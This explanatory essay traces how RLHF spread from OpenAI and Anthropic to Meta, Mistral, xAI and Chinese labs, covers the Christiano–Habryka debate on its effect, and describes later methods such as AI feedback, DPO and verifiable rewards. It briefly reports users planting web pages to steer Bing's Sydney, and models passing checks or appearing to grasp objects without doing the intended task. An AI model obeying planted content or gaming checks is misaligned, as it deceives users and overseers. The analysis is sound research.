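After the fourth version, Meta added PPO on top of rejection sampling. The main difference is that rejection sampling draws every answer in a round from the same version of the model, while PPO updates the model after each batch, so the next answers come from the updated model. Meta used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

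From the third RLHF version on, Meta's reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety. Because these reward models had helped train Llama 2-Chat, Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge, and the final version won more than 60% of those comparisons. Its lead was smaller with human raters. On about 4,000 prompts, the largest model beat ChatGPT 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, and Scialom has acknowledged that Llama 2 was weak at code.

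Meta's team had therefore roughly matched ChatGPT in ordinary conversation less than eight months after its release, without anyone known to have moved there from OpenAI or DeepMind.

### Which papers Meta relied on

Touvron and colleagues credit earlier work for most of the pipeline:

| Part of the training | Earlier work that Meta's researchers name |
|---|---|
| First examples for supervised fine-tuning | A public collection of instructions from Google researchers |
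| Reward model's loss, before the margin | InstructGPT |
| Conflict between helpfulness and safety | Anthropic's 2022 assistant |
| Picking the best of several answers | *Constitutional AI* |
| Fine-tuning on the answers picked | Scialom's earlier research on summaries |
| PPO against the reward model | OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries |
| KL penalty | OpenAI's 2020 work and InstructGPT |
| Reusing answers from earlier versions | Similar ideas in reinforcement learning for games |

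The core of Meta's method follows published choices, and Meta's researchers could have made the modest additions themselves. The method shows no sign of another lab's unpublished practices. This is what we would expect from a lab that learned RLHF from published work rather than from researchers who had moved there from other labs.

Two small attribution errors also suggest that Touvron and colleagues had not worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. They credit OpenAI's 2020 paper with first showing RLHF on summaries, although Ziegler and colleagues had done so in 2019. They also cite *Constitutional AI* for context distillation, which Askell and colleagues had introduced in 2021. People who had worked at those labs would have been less likely to make these mistakes, though insiders also get their own history wrong.

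The timing suggests that Meta built RLHF in 2023 because of competition more than because the method had been published. OpenAI's paper on summaries had been available since 2020 and InstructGPT since March 2022, but neither led Meta to release a chatbot trained with RLHF. Scialom's team got its budget and the support of Meta's leaders because of ChatGPT's success. The published work explains how Meta could then build RLHF so quickly.

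### Data and code that came with the papers

Meta also reused other groups' data. It gathered about 1.5 million public preference comparisons, more than a million of them from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Another 166,353 came from data Anthropic had released, and 176,625 came from OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. The OpenAI figure is far higher than the 64,832 that OpenAI had announced, perhaps because Meta also counted comparisons that OpenAI had made for evaluation.

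These datasets mattered most early on, when Meta used them to train its first reward models while it waited for data from its own annotators. Meta's own collection became larger than Anthropic's only with the sixth weekly batch. Touvron and colleagues then kept the public data because they saw no harm from it and thought it might make the reward model harder to exploit. They do not report how much it improved the final model.

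Public data could not replace Meta's own. Meta's researchers tested a reward model from Open Assistant, a volunteer project, that was much smaller than Meta's. It matched annotators' choices on 67.7% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons but only 53.8% of Meta's. On Meta's comparisons, GPT-4 matched 58.6% and Meta's own helpfulness model 63.2%. Part of the gap must come from the reward models' sizes and the difficulty of the pairs, but the result supports Meta's view that a reward model needs comparisons of replies from the current policy.

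OpenAI's 2019 code influenced work for longer outside the big companies. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, maintains a library called TRL for training language models by reinforcement learning. TRL's PPO code largely followed the structure Ziegler and colleagues had described. Scialom says Meta built its whole system itself, from the labelling contracts to the algorithms, so such libraries probably mattered less to Meta than to academics and small companies.

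Even public explanations could depend on personal contact. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, said on Interconnects that most of the information for his first article on RLHF at Hugging Face came from his guest, Louis, who was a researcher at EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models. Someone who learned the method from that article would appear to have learned it from a publication alone.

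Developers could also copy the results of RLHF without learning the method. Researchers at Berkeley trained Vicuna, an open chatbot, on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Before Llama 2, Scialom worked on Unnatural Instructions, a project in which an OpenAI model wrote both the instructions and the answers for a training dataset. He described this as a temporary solution for people without a well-trained model of their own, and Llama 2's team paid annotators instead.

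### Labelling companies as go-betweens

The companies that supply annotators may also have spread knowledge, because several labs used the same ones. Scale AI supplied OpenAI's contractors in 2019. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired people through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Anthropic found workers on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A freelancer could in principle have worked for both labs, and a labelling company could have offered one customer the tests and instructions it had developed for another.

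The labs' use of the same suppliers does not show that OpenAI's practices spread through them. Upwork mainly connects clients with workers, and Anthropic managed its workers quite differently from OpenAI. Scale AI was better placed to pass on experience because it ran its own quality checks, but no published account traces a particular practice from OpenAI through Scale AI to another lab.

Meta's experience suggests that suppliers passed on little of the method. Touvron and colleagues do not name their suppliers, but write that different ones produced very different results, so Meta had to check the data itself. Meta also set the annotators' tasks, asking for simple prompts at first and harder ones as the model improved. Scialom was unsure whether he needed 100,000 labels or ten million, and he should have had a better idea if a supplier had been able to explain how OpenAI or Anthropic worked.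 Suppliers would have had good reason to keep quiet, since their customers compete.

The labelling companies clearly did provide labour. Meta's weekly volume of annotations grew 45-fold over 14 batches as it took on more annotators and they got faster. OpenAI's researchers had spent months on a far smaller group of annotators in 2020. An existing labelling industry let Meta expand much faster than a lab that had to recruit everyone itself.

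### Founders with experience at Mistral and xAI

Some later companies were founded by people from earlier labs. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on the first Llama model, left Meta and co-founded the French company Mistral in 2023. Touvron and colleagues thank both for helping to start the Llama 2 project, and Scialom says he worked mainly with Lample on making the model follow instructions. The third founder, Arthur Mensch, came from DeepMind, where he co-wrote the paper on the language model Gopher with Geoffrey Irving and many of the researchers who later built Sparrow.

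Mistral nevertheless began with a simpler method than RLHF. *Mistral 7B* (2023) reports that the company made its first chat model by supervised fine-tuning on public instruction data. The next, a version of Mixtral, added direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model. Founders who knew about RLHF did not necessarily use all of it, perhaps because a new company could not spend millions of dollars on annotation.

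xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had a closer link to the early research. One of its co-founders was Toby Pohlen, who had co-written DeepMind's 2018 paper on learning Atari games from human preferences and had helped with Sparrow's software. Igor Babuschkin, another co-founder, had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. xAI reported that it had fine-tuned its first model, Grok-1, with extensive feedback from people and from an earlier Grok model. That could mean RLHF, but as with Bard, the word "feedback" alone does not establish it. xAI therefore fits the view that researchers carried the method with them, without adding much evidence for it.

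The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek cite the same published work as other labs. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes a reward model and PPO, and credits Anthropic for preference model pre-training, one of the few parts of RLHF that Anthropic had added itself. Because this step was unusual and fully described, Alibaba's use of it is good evidence that RLHF reached the company through publication. DeepSeek's first report on a general language model, *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), describes supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization, a method from Stanford. DeepSeek later used a variant of PPO that its own researchers had developed. The reports do not rule out help from people who had worked at American labs.

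### Meta's hiring in 2025

Two years after Llama 2, Meta began bringing in experience from other companies. In June 2025 it invested about $14 billion in Scale AI for 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became chief scientist of the new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

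The Scale AI deal also showed that other labs saw labelling companies as a possible source of leaks. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with it because labs worried that a company partly owned by Meta could reveal their research priorities.

Meta had used RLHF since Llama 2, so the new recruits cannot have brought the basic method. By then, Meta could also build on its own earlier models. Scialom says Llama 3's post-training began with answers written by Llama 2 and used almost none written by people. If Zhao and the others changed how Meta trains its models, they used what OpenAI and its rivals had learned after 2022.

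Much less of that was public. Scialom complained as early as 2023 that hardly anyone was publishing any more, which left him to make decisions worth millions of dollars by intuition. Meta may therefore have shifted from relying on papers to hiring researchers more because its competitors were becoming secretive than because RLHF was hard to learn from publications. Meta was also behind its rivals, which was reason enough to hire experienced researchers, whatever they knew about a particular method.

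## Whether other labs would have adopted it without its first researchers

Meta's experience shows that by 2023 a lab could build RLHF from published papers. But several people who wrote those papers were trying to make AI safer, and they might have chosen to work on something else. If they had, other researchers would have had to invent the method. Christiano and Habryka argued about this in the comments on Christiano's post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

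### What Christiano and Habryka disagreed about

Christiano thought that RLHF made little difference to AI companies' revenue at the time. He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder tricks could fix many obvious problems.

Habryka considered this the likely crux of their disagreement. He thought RLHF could train models for a wider range of goals, and that writing enough good examples would have taken far more work. He also thought examples gave developers less control over details such as keeping a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he called the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that written examples give finer control but produce worse models. He blamed the failure of earlier chatbots on much weaker underlying models.

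Christiano also expected commercial need to lead labs to RLHF as models improved. Habryka, who said he might be misremembering, recalled a related argument from earlier conversations with him: if the lack of RLHF had been holding back sales of language models, more capabilities researchers would already have been working on it. Later events counted against this argument. Few labs used RLHF on language models before ChatGPT, and afterwards the largest companies hurried to build something similar, so they had overlooked something valuable, which could have been RLHF or just the free chat window.

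Christiano had named John Schulman as someone who would have built RLHF or something equally good anyway, partly because Schulman had similar taste in methods. Habryka thought that Schulman, who also cared about safety, would probably have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

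Habryka's reply addresses whether anyone could have talked Schulman out of RLHF, but it does not show that Schulman would not have thought of it. Schulman's example is also weak evidence for Christiano's position, because Schulman worked at the company where Christiano's team had been developing the method since 2017. So Habryka's request for examples of RLHF teams outside Christiano's influence was reasonable, whatever Schulman's motives were.

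Christiano's recollections support both answers. He writes that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, which suggests that someone had to show it could work. But in a later reply he says that, judging by his conversations at OpenAI before he worked on RLHF, it was never remotely plausible that nobody would think of using reinforcement learning on language models. If both memories are accurate, the idea was common but few researchers were confident in it, so the early researchers probably affected when labs adopted RLHF more than whether they did.

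### A parallel project in Darmstadt

The best candidate for independent invention is *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, from the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany and Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model on human judgements of summaries and used it for reinforcement learning. Their paper appeared in September, the same month as OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language models. All six authors list university addresses, and they do not cite the 2017 paper on robots and games.

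They wanted to replace ROUGE, an automatic score that counts how many word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. Human raters disagreed with ROUGE on more than half of the individual summaries it scored as good.

Another group had already collected the ratings by having five crowdworkers score each summary from −1 to 1. There were five summaries for each of 500 news articles, which gave ten pairs per article and up to 5,000 comparisons in total. Böhm and colleagues used the same Bradley-Terry formula as the 2017 paper to train a reward model to score the higher-rated summary of each pair above the other. This generally worked better than training it to predict the ratings themselves. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with at most 0.33 for the automatic measures.

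The reinforcement learning was much more limited than OpenAI's. One system built summaries by copying whole sentences, and learned afresh for each article. The researchers gave it a bonus for every sentence it took from the article's first three. In the other system, one network picked sentences and another rewrote them. The reward for picking a sentence was the change it made to the summary's score:

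$$r_t = R(x, d_t) - R(x, d_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the article and $d_t$ is the draft after $t$ sentences. A sentence that raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7 earns a reward of 0.3. This reward trained only the network that picked sentences. The network that wrote the text had learned from examples and did not change, so the system had little need for a KL penalty to keep its writing coherent. Böhm and colleagues also had too little data to adjust BERT, the pre-trained language model that processed the texts for the reward model, so they left it unchanged.

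Five participants rated summaries of 30 articles from 1 to 3. The sentence-copying system scored highest, averaging 2.52, compared with 2.27 for the better of two rival systems. In a test of the rewriting system on 20 articles, three people rated the version trained on the learned reward higher 75% of the time and the version trained on ROUGE higher 15% of the time. These tests were small, but they support the main idea. Böhm and colleagues suggested trying the method next on translation and dialogue.

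They may have known about the 2017 paper without citing it. But three of them had already published a system in 2018 that learned to summarise by combining people's preferences with reinforcement learning, which is better evidence that they worked independently. They called it APRIL, the same name as Akrour's 2012 method, so they may have drawn on the older research rather than OpenAI's.

### How close other language researchers came

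Ziegler and colleagues describe several more projects that used human feedback or something like it to train language systems. By their account, these projects had many of the parts of RLHF but had put them together differently:

| Project | Task | Source of the reward | How the system learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2017 | Translation | An automatic score, altered to imitate human error | Reinforcement learning |
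| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | Translation | Human evaluations | Off-policy reward learning, which can use translations from another model |
| Yi and colleagues, 2019 | Dialogue | A reward learned from people | Supervised learning, after smoothing the rewards |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Dialogue | Signs of approval in conversations | A form of Q-learning, with a KL penalty |
| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | Summaries | A reward model fitted to pairs of human ratings | Reinforcement learning for choosing sentences |
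| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Summaries and writing style | A reward model fitted to human choices | PPO with a KL penalty |

Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that Böhm's paper studied news summaries in more detail, but describe their own work as broader and larger in scale because they fine-tuned large language models for both the reward model and the policy. This is a fair description of what work elsewhere still lacked. Their method also let a model learn new ways of writing, while Böhm's could only improve a model's choice of what to include.

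Habryka had asked for RLHF teams in other organisations. Researchers outside OpenAI could think of the central idea, as the Darmstadt group did, but that group was not building a chatbot and worked with a small set of existing ratings. A company would still have had to spend money on a large model and new human judgements. LaMDA's developers at Google had both in 2022 and still chose a simpler method, and Meta's team built RLHF only after ChatGPT had succeeded.

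### Comparing two OpenAI models

If RLHF barely improved on its substitutes, labs had less reason to develop it. Comparing OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with the newer text-davinci-003 seems to be a way to test how much RLHF improved on them, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning on only the second of the two.

Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the two soon after OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022:

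| Test | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying 250 restaurant and business reviews, with four examples in the prompt | 91.6% correct | 87.2% correct |
| Classifying the same reviews without examples | Much lower | More than 30% higher than the older model |
| Average length of a summary meant to be one sentence | 23 words | 42 words |
| Writing a rhyming poem | Mostly failed to rhyme | Rhymed |

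text-davinci-003 was better than the older model at following requests without examples, which is what most people type into a chatbot. It classified reviews without examples about as well as the older model did with them. But Scale had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003 and was advertising its own evaluation software, so it had two reasons to want to find an interesting improvement.

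The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022) quotes OpenAI's Jan Leike as saying that the new model got higher preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than the model it was built on. This fits Scale's results. RLHF can make a model much easier to use without teaching it much, and for a company selling a chatbot, that may be reason enough to adopt it.

The comparison cannot show what happens without human feedback, because text-davinci-002 was trained on highly rated outputs. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, corrects its author's earlier belief that the model was trained with RLHF. According to a description on the same page, its training also included examples written by people. A commenter raised the possibility, without knowing whether it was true, that some of the rated outputs came from models OpenAI had already trained by reinforcement learning. The newer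 model could also have learned from better data.

One commenter on Christiano's post, who had used OpenAI's models on most working days for about a year, saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a less clear one from that model to its successor. Another pointed out that the two newer models shared a stronger base model, GPT-3.5. The big improvement could therefore have come from the base model, the fine-tuning or both.

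The InstructGPT paper's comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning is better controlled because the models were the same size, but the supervised model learned only from human-written answers. Fine-tuning a model on its own best outputs, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat, is a stronger alternative, but it still uses a reward model to choose those outputs and replaces only the reinforcement learning algorithm.

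### What Microsoft's Bing chatbot can show

Habryka thought Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, settled the question. He believed Microsoft had spent a few months training it with the best available alternative to RLHF, and he called the result economically unviable. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. He noted that people who enjoyed provoking chatbots had also tried to misuse ChatGPT, with much less disastrous results.

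Habryka relied on guesses by the writer Gwern about Sydney's training. If those guesses were wrong and Microsoft did use some RLHF, Sydney's behaviour would instead show that RLHF does not prevent such failures.

Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in ways unrelated to RLHF. It could search the web, and some users planted pages there to influence its answers. One commenter gave this as a reason ordinary test scores might not predict how a chatbot would handle hostile users. This supports Habryka's concern about a chatbot's worst answers, but it also means Sydney faced attacks that ChatGPT at the time did not.

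Poor training could explain some of the failures too. One commenter pointed out that LaMDA, like text-davinci-002, did not repeat itself as Sydney did, despite having no RLHF. Another suggested Character.AI as another example, since its chatbots impressed many users and seemed to rely on prompts and fine-tuning on role-play. That commenter acknowledged, though, that the company might have used RLHF on the underlying models.

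In a fair test, two chatbots would be built from the same base model, one with RLHF and one with the best alternative, using the same budget for human feedback and the same tools. Hostile users would try both. The Bing case had none of these controls, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison in the InstructGPT paper.

### Guesses about how much RLHF sped up AI

Habryka's first guess was that ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. When Christiano called the figure unreasonable, Habryka explained it step by step:

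1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion.
2. The total could vary by about half from year to year, or $100 billion to $250 billion.
3. About half of that variation depended on which products succeeded, which leaves $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. ChatGPT would therefore need to account for only 8% to 20% of the product-dependent part to add $10 billion.

Habryka's result depends heavily on the first number. Another commenter calculated that if four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, each could hire about 55,000 people at $300,000 a year and still spend twice as much on equipment as on salaries. The commenter thought $50 billion for all the major companies together was more realistic. If that were the total for the whole industry, Habryka's steps would leave only $12.5 billion, and ChatGPT would have to account for 80% of it.

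Christiano had also objected that if every important event had such a large effect, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. A later reply in the thread defended Habryka on this point. For independent causes, the variances add up, and the effects themselves do not. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for 100 causes that each move it by $10 billion:

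$$100 \times (\$10\text{ billion})^2 = (\$100\text{ billion})^2$$

Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was probably happy to accept the figure of $10 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about how much sooner the extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Habryka expected a disproportionate share of the money to go to AGI research, and worried that Google and Microsoft would race each other.

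| Whose guess | What might have sped up progress | How much sooner powerful AI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Perhaps a few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano added the guess about his own work in a footnote long after he wrote the post, and called it wild. He put the acceleration at a few tenths of a percent over the period. His two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. In the same footnote, he wrote that people overestimate RLHF's practical effect compared with other ways of training a model.

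The guesses about ChatGPT's impact cover much more than RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of that impact to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks on his figures. The effect of Christiano's team could be smaller, because someone else might have developed RLHF in time for ChatGPT or soon after. None of these figures is an estimate of how much longer other labs would have taken to adopt RLHF without its first researchers.

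### Whether, when and in what form

Some lab would almost certainly have trained language models on human preferences eventually. Researchers in Darmstadt had the main idea by 2019, several groups were working on related methods, and companies selling chatbots had an obvious reason to want answers that people like. The only serious doubt is whether those companies would have settled for a simpler method.

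The delay is harder to estimate. OpenAI took more than four years to get from Irving's new language team in 2018 to ChatGPT. If a lab had started after GPT-3 came out in 2020, it would have reached the same point in late 2024 on that schedule. It could have gone faster because GPT-3 was a much better starting point than the models OpenAI had in 2018. This suggests a delay of up to about two years, but that is also a guess and assumes a lab would have started promptly.

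It also assumes that GPT-3 would have appeared on time. Amodei has said he wanted larger language models so that RLHF would work on them. Without RLHF, OpenAI might have been slower to build GPT-3. Christiano thought the strongest case against his group was that people concerned about safety had helped train language models, not that they had developed RLHF.

A delay would have mattered even if adoption was inevitable. When a commenter argued that work others would have done anyway must have had no net effect, Christiano replied that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. His defence of RLHF therefore depends on the acceleration being small and on the safety research that RLHF made possible being worth more.

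The form the method would take was probably the least certain part. Labs might have fine-tuned models on their highest-rated answers, filtered replies as LaMDA did, or used ratings in place of comparisons. Christiano preferred RLHF partly because it was cleaner and let developers change the reward, which some cruder methods did not allow. His group had also discussed the possibility that later models might predict human judgements well enough that developers would not need to collect new ones.

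## Whether today's frontier labs still use the same method

Labs kept changing RLHF after they adopted it. Developers replaced some human comparisons with a model's judgements, found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and began rewarding models for answers that a program can check. A lab that adopted the method in 2022 or 2023 may therefore now train its newest models largely in some other way. There is also much less public evidence about how labs train models today than about how they began using RLHF.

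### What the labs disclose about their current models

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss functions and the size of their datasets. They now disclose some information because the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Both companies used the same standard form.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" under both text and images. This confirms that Anthropic still uses preference data in reinforcement learning, but the summary does not specify whether the preferences came from people or models.

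In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it uses outside platforms to hire workers who help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats the sentence. So people still choose between outputs at Anthropic, and their choices are presumably part of the preference data. But the cards' section on the training process doesn't mention a reward model or name an algorithm.

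Anthropic says it may also train on chats from users who click a feedback button or agree to share their data, but it doesn't explain whether the rating itself affects the reward. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, so it is more like the labels Google collected for LaMDA than like a preference comparison.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions no preference data, reward model or reinforcement learning. It lists synthetic data, conversations from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and material that OpenAI and its vendors create, including examples of office work from experienced professionals. The omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using the method, because the form has no question about training algorithms and the vendors' material could include preference comparisons.

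OpenAI writes in its GPT-5.5 system card that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and that human trainers supply some of its data. In a safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes better behaviour partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning". The grader could be a reward model trained on human choices, another language model with written instructions, or a program that checks answers.

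| Lab | Model | Date | What the lab discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Preference data used in reinforcement learning; workers who select preferences. No reward model mentioned in the data summary |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Workers who select preferences. No reward model or reinforcement learning mentioned in the section on the training process |
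| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Data from human trainers; reinforcement learning for reasoning |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Grading during reinforcement learning. No preference data or reward model mentioned in the data summary |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 | July 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning |
| Meta | Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | Human comparisons, two reward models, rejection sampling and PPO |
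| xAI | Grok-1 | 2023 | Feedback from people and from an earlier Grok model |

Google's description of Gemini 2.5 mentions a reward model and reinforcement learning, both used in RLHF in the narrow sense. However, developers can train reward models on judgements from AI as well as from people. The Meta and xAI entries are three years old, so they don't show how those companies train their models today.

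The other companies have also released newer models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three Gemini 4 models from the same month. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in Anthropic's summary of its training in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The training may still have changed, since a company can reuse a general paragraph while changing its methods.

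### When a model makes the comparisons

The smallest change to RLHF is to have a model, rather than people, compare the answers. Anthropic introduced its version in *Constitutional AI* in December 2022. It started with a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful, and had it criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests according to written principles. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers produced a new model, which wrote pairs of answers to more such requests. A language model then judged which answer in each pair better fitted one of the principles. Anthropic trained a reward model on these judgements of harmlessness and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

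The mathematics hardly changes. In the 2017 loss function, the label $\mu$ records a person's choice. A model can instead give a probability. If it is 80% confident in the first of two answers, the label becomes 0.8 and 0.2. With the scores of 1.2 and 0.2 from the earlier example, the loss is

$$0.8 \times 0.31 + 0.2 \times 1.31 = 0.51$$

Where AI feedback replaces human comparisons, it removes most of the labour. Developers can also change a principle and relabel the same answers without giving people new instructions and paying them for more hours. People instead influence the results by wording the principles and training the model that applies them. If that model favours long answers or misapplies a principle, the reward model will learn the same fault, and people may never check the individual judgements that would reveal it.

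In *Lecture 1* of his course, Lambert says that RLHF got its name from human feedback "but today much of it is AI feedback". He gives no percentage and doesn't distinguish companies that publish their methods from those that keep them secret.

Anthropic still writes that post-training aims to make Claude behave according to the values in its constitution. The word "constitution" links its current models to the 2022 Constitutional AI paper, but it refers to the values, not the method used to teach them. Anthropic could teach them through AI comparisons, human comparisons, written examples or a mixture.

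### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. Its loss function follows from the objective that RLHF already used, the average reward minus the KL penalty. The best policy for that objective, $\pi^*$, has the form given earlier, with $\rho$ as the fixed starting model and $Z(x)$ as the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

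$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible reply to the prompt. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. Putting what remains into the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

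$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the better reply and $y_l$ the worse one. When training starts, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the better reply's log-probability from −40 to −38 and lowers the worse one's from −39 to −42, the log-ratios become 2 and −3. Their difference is 5, which a $\beta$ of 0.1 scales to 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47.

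The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. If the better reply's log-probability fell to −41 and the worse one's to −45, the gap would still be 5 and the loss still 0.47, even though the reply people preferred had become less likely. SLiC-HF, Google's method of the same year, guards against this with a separate term for a reference answer.

DPO's equivalence to RLHF also applies only to the ideal solution, and the two methods differ in actual training. In RLHF, the policy keeps writing new replies and the reward model scores them. DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it gets no information about new kinds of replies that the policy starts to produce. The 2017 researchers had seen an agent go wrong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. Developers who use DPO can reduce the problem by collecting comparisons in rounds, though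 this makes the method more complicated.

Lambert estimates that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance while being far simpler and cheaper. The figure is a rule of thumb, though he has used DPO for several open models. He adds that reinforcement learning generally performs better in comparisons of the two, although the evidence is mixed. That trade-off suits a small developer better than a company for which a slightly better chatbot is worth millions of dollars. Lambert says DPO dominated open models in 2024, but that doesn't show how many closed models used it.

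### Rewards from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces human preferences with automatic checks. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, and software compares the result with the known answer or runs tests on the code. A correct result earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

No reward model has to guess what people would think, but developers can still keep the KL penalty. The formula for the best policy then shows what the training does. A weight $\beta$ of 0.5 multiplies the probability of each correct answer by $e^{1/0.5}$, or 7.4, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A model that starts with a 20% chance of solving a problem would therefore reach

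$$\frac{0.2 \times 7.4}{0.2 \times 7.4 + 0.8} = 65\%$$

If the starting model never solves the problem, every attempt gets a reward of 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. The 2017 method could help in such cases because a person can prefer the more promising of two failed attempts, as people did in the driving game Enduro.

A checker can also be wrong, because a program may pass every test without doing what its user wanted, just as the simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp the object. But a fixed answer key, unlike a reward model, does not get less accurate as the policy's behaviour changes.

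For many requests, such as writing a condolence letter, a program cannot determine which of two answers is better. According to Lambert, preference training changes the style and flexibility of whole answers, while training on checkable answers improves performance on verifiable questions and can carry over to more complex work with tools. A lab that needs both kinds of improvement therefore has reason to keep both stages of training.

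Training for such work also has the model take many actions in an environment and see the results, as the simulated robot did in 2017. In ordinary RLHF, a language model receives a prompt, writes one reply and gets one score. Lambert describes 2026 as a period of training models as agents, over many turns. Unlike in 2017, people don't have to compare recordings of what the model did.

### How much still rests on human comparisons

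The share of post-training that depends on human comparisons is unknown for the closed labs. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's data summary gives the number of comparisons, or divides the judgements between people and models. The best available indication is Lambert's comparison of three training recipes whose developers described them publicly:

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) | DeepSeek R1 (2025) |
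|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for supervised fine-tuning | About 10,000 | About 1 million | More than 100,000 |
| Preference data | About 100,000 | About 1 million | Generated from the current policy |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | About 100,000 | About 10,000, with checkable answers | No figure |

Tülu 3 is an open training recipe, and DeepSeek R1 is a Chinese reasoning model. The figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude at best. For example, Ouyang and colleagues reported about 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, less than a third of Lambert's number.

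Preferences became more important between InstructGPT and Tülu 3 as measured by the amount of data, and Tülu 3 used about 100 times as many preferences as checkable prompts. But Lambert says that developers now use far more computing in every stage and devote a growing share of it to checkable answers. Both trends can be true because a model can make many long attempts at one mathematics problem, while comparing two existing replies takes little computing.

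Neither measure shows how much each stage affects the finished model. A fairly small set of human choices can determine its tone, what it refuses and how much it flatters users, even if most of the computing goes to mathematics and code. Lambert recalls that RLHF had a reputation for contributing little beyond style, but style may be a large part of what a chatbot's customers notice.

The increase in preference data does not necessarily mean that people did more work, because models may have supplied many of the judgements. Anthropic still uses workers for preference selection, so AI feedback has not completely replaced people there. Those workers could be making comparisons on a large scale, or making a small number to check and correct the AI judge.

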